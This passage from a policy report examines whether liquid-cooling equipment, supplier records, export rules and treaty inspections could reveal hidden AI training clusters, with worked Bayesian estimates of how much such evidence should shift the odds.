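Existing suppliers can also expand very quickly. The investment firm KKR, which owned CoolIT from May 2023 until it sold the company to Ecolab, says it increased CoolIT's CDU production capacity 25-fold, according to Texas Lawbook. KKR agreed to the sale in March 2026, so capacity would have roughly tripled each year. KKR had good reason to present its ownership as a success, but even half that increase would be remarkable. A leading chip factory would be hard to expand nearly that fast.

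Newcomers can win business too. Dell'Oro Group cites the rapid growth of Aaon, a company best known for rooftop air conditioners, as evidence that a close partnership with one hyperscaler can quickly bring market share.

Nvidia's approval of suppliers could narrow the search, because buyers who want support for an expensive rack have a reason to use parts that Nvidia has tested. A government could start with the companies that make those parts. But approval doesn't necessarily keep the number of suppliers small, since at least eight companies make manifolds for Nvidia's rack standard. A state secretly running smuggled accelerators would also care less about Nvidia's support, and Huawei's systems don't depend on it.

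Open designs such as Google's Deschutes CDU make it easier for new manufacturers to enter the market, so investigators would have more factories to watch. The published design might help them in one way, since they would know exactly what a Deschutes unit looks like and what it can do.

The suppliers' nationality may matter more than their number. The US government could demand records from Vertiv or CoolIT, but it has no such power over a Chinese manufacturer that sells to a Chinese state project. Without a treaty, it would have to rely on spies, intercepted communications or public tenders. The records it could get most easily are therefore the least likely to cover a rival's secret cluster.

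### Lessons from nuclear purchases

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies have long watched trade in nuclear equipment by using informants, intercepting shipments and sharing intelligence. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by requiring Iran to report a wide range of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body.

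Baker applies the idea to AI in an appendix on how inspectors might account for advanced chips. The suggested ways to find an undeclared data center include monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run it, checking satellite images, and conducting challenge inspections, which allow inspectors to visit almost any location in a country. Baker presents the scheme as an illustration of what would be possible rather than a policy recommendation, and doesn't single out cooling equipment.

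A case from Syria shows how purchase records can cast doubt on a buyer's explanation. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for shielding hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

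The IAEA learned about the Syrian reactor from Western intelligence agencies, after Israel had bombed it. The barite records helped only later, by contradicting Syria's explanation. Cooling records might be most useful in the same way. If satellite images drew attention to a building that its owner called a warehouse, the owner would find it very hard to explain an order for 50 CDUs at that address.

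In 2025, Baker and colleagues suggested that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers, because these buildings contain many specialized components besides chips. But they class this as one of 15 supplementary methods, which are either too narrow to complete any part of verification or can clearly be evaded even when done well.

They still see some value in making evasion harder. A state that avoids the big CDU makers has to find another manufacturer or build its own units, and either choice involves more people who might talk. This is a fair point about a large site, but a small one needs so few CDUs that evasion might add only a handful of people.

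### How many records would inspectors have to check?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and others, would require chipmakers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. International inspectors could then check samples of them. Scher and colleagues expect this to work even against secret government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

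The same method could be tried on CDUs. Baker gives a formula for sampling chips that also works here:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

In this version, $N$ is the number of CDUs sold, $M$ is the number that went to a hidden site, and $n$ is how many sales the inspectors must trace to find at least one of those $M$ units with probability $p$. Suppose manufacturers sell 10,000 CDUs in a year, enough for about 18 gigawatts of halls like the one in the example. The table shows how many sales the inspectors would have to trace for a 90% chance of finding a unit that went to the hidden site.

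| Hidden site | CDUs it needs | Sales to trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 560 | about 40 |
| 100 MW | 56 | about 410 |
| 10 MW | 6 | about 3,800 |

Sampling would work well against large sites and poorly against small ones. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 field inspections a year, according to Baker. The work would be lighter than the last row suggests, because inspectors could check dozens of CDUs in one visit to a large hall.

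The calculation also assumes that every CDU appears in the records and that inspectors can tell when one is missing from its declared location. A state could defeat the method, whatever the sample size, by building its own CDUs, buying them from a manufacturer outside the treaty, or using air cooling.

### Checking a declared buyer

The BIS guidance of May 2025 uses cooling to check whether chips could run in the building a buyer has named. One of its 11 new warning signs is a data center that does not affirm it has the necessary infrastructure.

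BIS also recommends that sellers get this assurance in writing. The statement should confirm that the data center can run the type of server being exported and that the end user is authorized to operate there. BIS also considers it good practice for suppliers to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement.

A visit could be a strong test of whether racks are going to the stated site when only liquid can cool them. An auditor at a hall due to receive 662 GB300 racks could ask to see the CDUs, the order for them or a set of liquid-to-air units. If the owner had none of these and no plans to buy any, the racks would almost certainly be going somewhere else. The test is much weaker for H200s or B300s in air-cooled servers, because the auditor would have to judge whether the room had enough airflow.

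Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a smuggler could show the auditor a real data center with plenty of cooling, take delivery there and then send the servers to another country. To catch this, someone would have to return later and check that the servers were still there.

The guidance doesn't put CDUs themselves under export control. The control categories it lists cover advanced chips and products that contain them, such as servers, and a CDU contains no accelerator. The guidance mentions cooling only as something a data center should have, so an exporter can apparently ship CDUs to most customers without the license that the servers would need. But BIS also describes broader "catch-all" rules, which can require a license when an exporter knows that a product will help train an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain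 other countries. Some of their wording refers to goods subject to US export rules in general, so they might cover an American CDU in such a case.

BIS encourages chip exporters to ask whether a customer will use the goods, hold them in stock or resell them, and to get the next buyer's name and address if the customer plans to resell. CDU sellers have no similar guidance, so their records may not show where a unit goes after the first sale.

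### From an order to a site

An order for 56 CDUs of 2 MW each shows that somebody expects to remove up to about 112 MW of heat with liquid, if the coolant warms as much as the rating assumes. With the design details, an engineer could probably tell whether the units were for accelerator racks or for a more modest enterprise system. The order doesn't prove that anyone has installed the units or show whether they would be used for training or inference.

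Spare units make even the number of sites uncertain. A gigawatt campus built like the example hall needs 560 CDUs. If its owner bought one spare for every ten, the 56 extra units would not seem odd, but they could cool nine hidden clusters of 10 MW each.

Resale raises the same difficulty. An owner who retires a cluster may sell any CDUs that still work. The original supplier's records would still list the old address unless the buyer asked for service or parts.

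Framework contracts are also hard to interpret, because a large cloud company may agree on a price and a total quantity for many sites, then decide later where each batch goes. An order for 560 identical CDUs could be for one gigawatt campus or ten separate halls, and even the buyer may not have decided which. Cordovil, the Dell'Oro analyst, says very large projects are falling behind schedule, which gives owners another reason to store equipment or send it elsewhere.

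An investigator would learn more from records made after the sale than from the contract. A delivery note is more specific than a framework contract, but it may only give the address of a warehouse. The best evidence in a supplier's files is probably the technician's report from starting up the coolant distribution units, because it shows that they were working in a particular hall on a particular date. Records of later service visits could show whether they are still there.

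## How much should evidence of liquid cooling change an estimate?

A service report showing 20 large CDUs at work in one building is much stronger evidence of an AI training cluster than a report that the building has some liquid cooling. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much stronger. Its odds form is

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid O)}$$

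Here $T$ means that the site is an AI training cluster, $O$ that it is anything else, and $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the observer sees the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%.

### Any liquid cooling

Suppose an observer learns that a large data center of unknown use has some liquid cooling. The calculation needs three inputs, and all of them are assumptions:

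- The prior is 5%, so one such site in 20 is an AI training cluster.
- 70% of training clusters use liquid cooling. The other 30% allows for air-cooled clusters such as New Carlisle.
- 22% of other sites use it. This borrows the share of organizations that reported direct liquid cooling to Uptime Institute in 2025.

The likelihood ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.22, or 3.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 3.2 gives a probability of about 14%. Counting sites gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 sites, 50 are training clusters, and 35 of those use liquid cooling. Of the other 950, 209 also use it. That makes 244 sites with liquid cooling, of which 35, or about 14%, are training clusters.

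If the observer instead learns that the site has no liquid cooling, the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.78, or 0.38, and the probability falls to about 2%.

The calculation needs the share of large buildings without a training cluster that have liquid cooling, and the 22% is a poor substitute for it. The 22% is a share of organizations, and the share of buildings could be only about a fifth as high. In that case, finding liquid cooling would raise the probability to 46%. But large sites use liquid cooling more often. In Uptime Institute's *Cooling Systems Survey 2024* (2024), at least 38% of respondents with a data center of 20 MW or more already used some. With 38% as the input, the probability rises to only 9%.

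### Tens of megawatts for one building

Now suppose the observer has reliable records of tens of megawatts of CDU capacity in one building. If 70% of training clusters would show this but only 1% of other sites would, the likelihood ratio is 70, and the probability rises from 5% to about 79%. Of the 1,000 sites, the same 35 training clusters fit the evidence, along with only about ten other sites.

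The 70% is reasonable only for clusters that draw tens of megawatts themselves, since a smaller one wouldn't need so much cooling plant. The 2024 survey offers some support for the 1%. It found that 22% of respondents used direct liquid cooling, but nearly half of those users had it in less than 10% of their racks. Only 5% of users, or about 1% of all respondents, said they had data centers that mainly relied on it.

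But that 5% is about five people, and their data centers may have been small. Another 17% of users reported "substantial" use. If their sites also had tens of megawatts of CDUs, the share of other sites would be nearly 5%, and the probability would reach only 43%.

The table shows how the results change when one assumption is halved or doubled. Doubling 70% is impossible, so that row uses 100%.

| Change | Some liquid cooling found | No liquid cooling | Tens of MW of CDUs found |
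|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 2.0% | 79% |
| Prior of 2.5% | 8% | 1.0% | 64% |
| Prior of 10% | 26% | 4.1% | 89% |
| 35% of training clusters have it | 8% | 4.2% | 65% |
| 100% of training clusters have it | 19% | 0% | 84% |
| Half as many other sites have it | 25% | 1.7% | 88% |
| Twice as many other sites have it | 8% | 2.7% | 65% |

The large quantity of liquid cooling is still good evidence if any one input is wrong by a factor of two. If all three inputs were wrong by that much in the unfavorable direction, the large quantity would give a probability of 31%. Finding some liquid cooling would then lower the probability from 2.5% to 2.0%, because other sites would be more likely than training clusters to have it.

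### Failing to find liquid cooling

The estimate falls to 2% only if the observer knows there is no liquid cooling. Usually the observer has just failed to find any, which is much weaker evidence because CDUs are indoors and few suppliers publish their orders.

Suppose an outsider would learn about liquid cooling only 20% of the time when a site has it. The chance of finding nothing is then 86% at a training cluster and about 96% at another site. The ratio of these is 0.90, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the site is a training cluster from 5% to 4.5%.

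An owner determined to avoid attention can choose air cooling, which weakens the evidence further. In the table, if the share of training clusters with liquid cooling is halved to 35%, even confirming that a site has no liquid cooling lowers the probability only to 4.2%.

### Training, inference or frontier

The 1% also depends on how many of the other sites are inference sites, which can contain the same racks and CDUs as training clusters. If inference sites are common, far more than 1% of other sites will have large liquid cooling plants.

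The next table divides the 1,000 sites into three groups. The numbers are again assumptions, including the guess that inference sites are as common as training clusters.

| Type of site | Number | Share with tens of MW of CDUs | Sites with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training cluster | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| Accelerators used only for inference | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Everything else | 900 | 1% | 9 |

Of the 69 sites with the plant, 60 have accelerators, so the probability of accelerators is 87%. The probability of a training cluster is 51%, compared with 79% in the simpler calculation. If one training cluster in ten were large enough to count as frontier, and frontier clusters were as likely as the others to have the plant, the probability of a frontier cluster would be about 5%.

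The same observation can therefore be strong evidence of accelerators but weak evidence of frontier training. Once the observer knows that a site has accelerators, the CDUs have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 between training and inference (0.70 divided by 0.50). This assumes that training clusters use liquid cooling more often than inference clusters. If both used it equally often, the CDUs wouldn't help to distinguish them.

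The prior is much higher for the broadest question, whether a site does any AI computing, since roughly a third of operators did some training or inference in 2025. But many of them run small systems that need no CDUs, so the share of AI sites with large liquid cooling plants would be far below 70%.

### Where the prior comes from

A prior is usually the number of training clusters divided by the number of all sites the observer might have been looking at. Both numbers are uncertain.

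In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that there were about 500 data centers above 10 MW, about 140 of them above 100 MW. They added up the sites that large technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total power consumption. They believed only a small fraction of the large sites held considerable AI clusters.

Their estimate is now more than three years old. They expected the market to grow about 10% a year and thought capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. If the number of large sites grew at those rates, there would be about 690 to 1,570 by late 2026. The true number could be lower, because much of the new capacity is in very large campuses.

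Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. Their average use is typically 60 to 80% of that capacity, or about 12 to 16 gigawatts. Pilz and Heim put the entire industry's consumption at about 45 gigawatts in 2023, so the balance between AI and everything else has changed greatly since their count.

Dividing the 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog by the estimated number of large data centers gives 6 to 14%. However, the catalog covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% range 30 to 79%). If the missing sites were the same average size, there would be about 215 sites in total, or 14 to 31% of large data centers. The missing sites are probably smaller, which would mean more of them, though some would fall below 10 MW. The 99 also include some sites still under construction.

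Epoch AI counts any site that runs specialized AI hardware, whether for training or inference. If half of these sites were training clusters, the prior would be between 3 and 16%. An assumption of 5% is near the low end of that range. With a prior of 15%, finding some liquid cooling would raise the probability that a site is a training cluster to 36%, and finding tens of megawatts of CDUs would raise it to 93%.

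The prior also depends on how the observer came across the building. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. If the building could be any of those, 1% would be a high prior, and even finding tens of megawatts of CDUs would raise the probability only to 41%. If a newspaper had already reported that an AI company was building at the address, the prior might be above 50%.

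A treaty inspector has a harder problem. If known AI sites have already been declared and one hidden cluster remains among 1,000 other large sites, the prior for each is 0.1%, and finding tens of megawatts of CDUs raises it to only 6.5%. This can still be useful, because it would cut the list of sites to visit from 1,000 to about 11, with a 70% chance that the hidden cluster was among them. A list of all sites with any liquid cooling would have about 220 entries. Both figures assume that the inspector has complete records and that the owner hasn't deliberately avoided liquid cooling.

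### How the ratio changes over time

Liquid cooling has spread much faster among accelerators than among data center operators in general. The table below takes its 2024 and 2025 figures for AI data centers from TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025). TrendForce's later *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) forecasts that 53% of AI chips will be liquid-cooled in 2026 and nearly 60% in 2027, and that shipments of Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks will double in 2026. In Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of organizations using direct liquid cooling stayed at 22% from 2024 to 2025.

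The table uses TrendForce's figures for the chance that a site with accelerators has liquid cooling, and an assumed constant 22% for other sites.

| Year | Sites with accelerators | Other sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 22% | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 33% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 53% | 22% | 2.4 |
| 2027 | 60% | 22% | 2.7 |

The trend is more reliable than the individual ratios. TrendForce counts chips while Uptime Institute counts organizations, and an organization needs only one liquid-cooled system to be among the 22%, so the 2024 ratio of 0.6 doesn't show that liquid cooling was evidence against AI that year. But the evidence has probably become several times stronger since then.

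That could reverse if ordinary servers adopted liquid cooling. If the share at other sites doubled to 44% by 2027, the ratio would fall to 1.4, slightly below its 2025 level.

An observer should also use the year the owner equipped the building, rather than the year of the observation. A hall filled with H100s in 2023 may still be training models with air cooling, so a lack of liquid cooling is weaker evidence against training there than in a hall that opened in 2026. The owner also matters. TrendForce reports that Google uses liquid cooling in more than 80% of its AI servers, whereas Amazon has filled entire campuses with air-cooled accelerators.

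### How the ratio and the prior change by country

The likelihood ratio is lower in China because efficiency rules encourage owners to install liquid cooling at ordinary sites, and training clusters there can use accelerators that air can still cool. If half of Chinese training clusters use liquid cooling and 10% of other sites do, as in China Telecom's order for modular data centers, the ratio is 5. If half of the other sites also use it, which is the share the telecom carriers hoped to reach in new projects, the ratio is 1 and liquid cooling is not evidence of a training cluster. The Uptime Institute figures include too few Chinese respondents to show which share is closer to the truth.

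Elsewhere, the larger difference is in the prior. Pilz and Heim thought that about a third of all data centers were in the United States, a quarter in Europe and a fifth in China. AI computing is much more concentrated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US foreign policy institute, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. It also says that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

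A large European data center is therefore less likely to be an AI training cluster than an American one of the same size. If the prior were 1% in Europe and 10% in the United States, finding tens of megawatts of CDUs would raise the probability to 41% in Europe and 89% in the United States, with the same likelihood ratio. But a prior based on publicly known sites could be too low for a country that was hiding a cluster, because the count would not include it.

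### Adding a second clue

Observers often have other evidence, which may include the building's power per square meter of floor. A 10 MW cluster in 2,000 square meters, the size Koopmanschap and Barten use, draws 5 kW per square meter. Pilz and Heim's typical new data center of 20 MW would draw 2 kW per square meter if it filled their average site of 10,000 square meters. They warn that published areas may cover the whole campus, the building or only the computer rooms, so observers have to check that the areas they compare cover the same kind of space.

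If 80% of training clusters draw more than 4 kW per square meter and only 5% of other sites do, high power density alone would have a likelihood ratio of 16. Multiplying that by the CDUs' ratio of 70 gives 1,120, which would raise a 5% prior to 98%.

That multiplication is wrong because dense racks lead to both the CDUs and the high power density, so most sites with tens of megawatts of CDUs will have a high power density whatever their computers do. Hut 8's Vega mine, for example, has CDUs on that scale and draws about 14 kW per square meter, nearly three times the density of the 10 MW cluster.

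The correct calculation uses the chance of seeing the second clue at sites that already have the first:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid T)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid T)}{P(E_1 \mid O)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, T)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, O)}$$

$E_1$ is the CDU capacity and $E_2$ is the power density. Suppose that, among sites with tens of megawatts of CDUs, 95% of training clusters and 80% of other sites have a high power density. The second ratio is then only 1.2, so the probability rises from 79% to 81%, far short of 98%.

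The site's total power adds little for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and utility records independent and recommend combining them. They are right that one can succeed where the other fails, because a building disguised as a warehouse may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. Utility records can also correct a miscount of chillers. But neither source helps much to identify what uses the power, since a Bitcoin mine or a supercomputer would also need a lot of electricity and a large cooling plant.

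Some evidence that seems independent of the cooling equipment is derived from it. For example, Epoch AI calculated the IT power of Huawei's buildings at Horinger from their cooling equipment, so treating that power figure as further evidence would count the cooling equipment twice.

### More independent clues

The most useful second clue is one that would rarely be found at sites that could be mistaken for a training cluster. Evidence about chips, networks, staff and the owner's plans can help because it isn't just another measure of the site's heat.

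A confirmed delivery of accelerators would rule out a Bitcoin mine or a supercomputer that has only general-purpose processors. In the example with 1,000 sites, if none of the nine in the "everything else" group has accelerators, the delivery would eliminate all nine, leaving 35 training clusters and 25 inference sites. The probability that the site has accelerators would rise from 87% to 100%, but the probability that it is a training cluster would rise only from 51% to 58%.

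A lack of shipment records is weaker evidence, especially in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. An observer who ruled out every building without a recorded delivery could miss a very large cluster.

Network equipment helps identify the type of computer and the scale of the job. Mining servers exchange very little data with one another, while accelerators training one model exchange a lot, so a large order for fast switches and optical transceivers would make a mine unlikely. It would also show that the owner could link many racks into one cluster, which is more useful for training than for serving many separate copies of a small model. But large models also need fast links for inference, and some supercomputers have similar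 networks. Intercepted internet traffic is a poor substitute for equipment records because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the distinctive traffic of training stays inside the cluster.

Some staff know what the computers are running, which equipment records don't show. Scher and Thiergart include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities among the possible sources. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could work even if a developer split its computing between relatively small clusters. Suppose a credible account from an engineer is ten times more likely if the site trains models than if it doesn't. That account would raise the probability of a training cluster from 58%, the estimate after the delivery record, to 93%. Job advertisements would be weaker evidence, since a developer's researchers can work far from its computers.

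Company statements can also reveal what a site is for, as VNET's did at Ulanqab. They are most credible when the company would gain little by exaggerating or when a false claim would be easy to expose. A developer seeking investors has a reason to describe an ordinary data center as an AI site, and a state with a hidden cluster has a reason to describe it as an ordinary data center. News stories that repeat the same announcement count as one piece of evidence, but satellite images can provide an independent check, as they did for FAS at Ajman.
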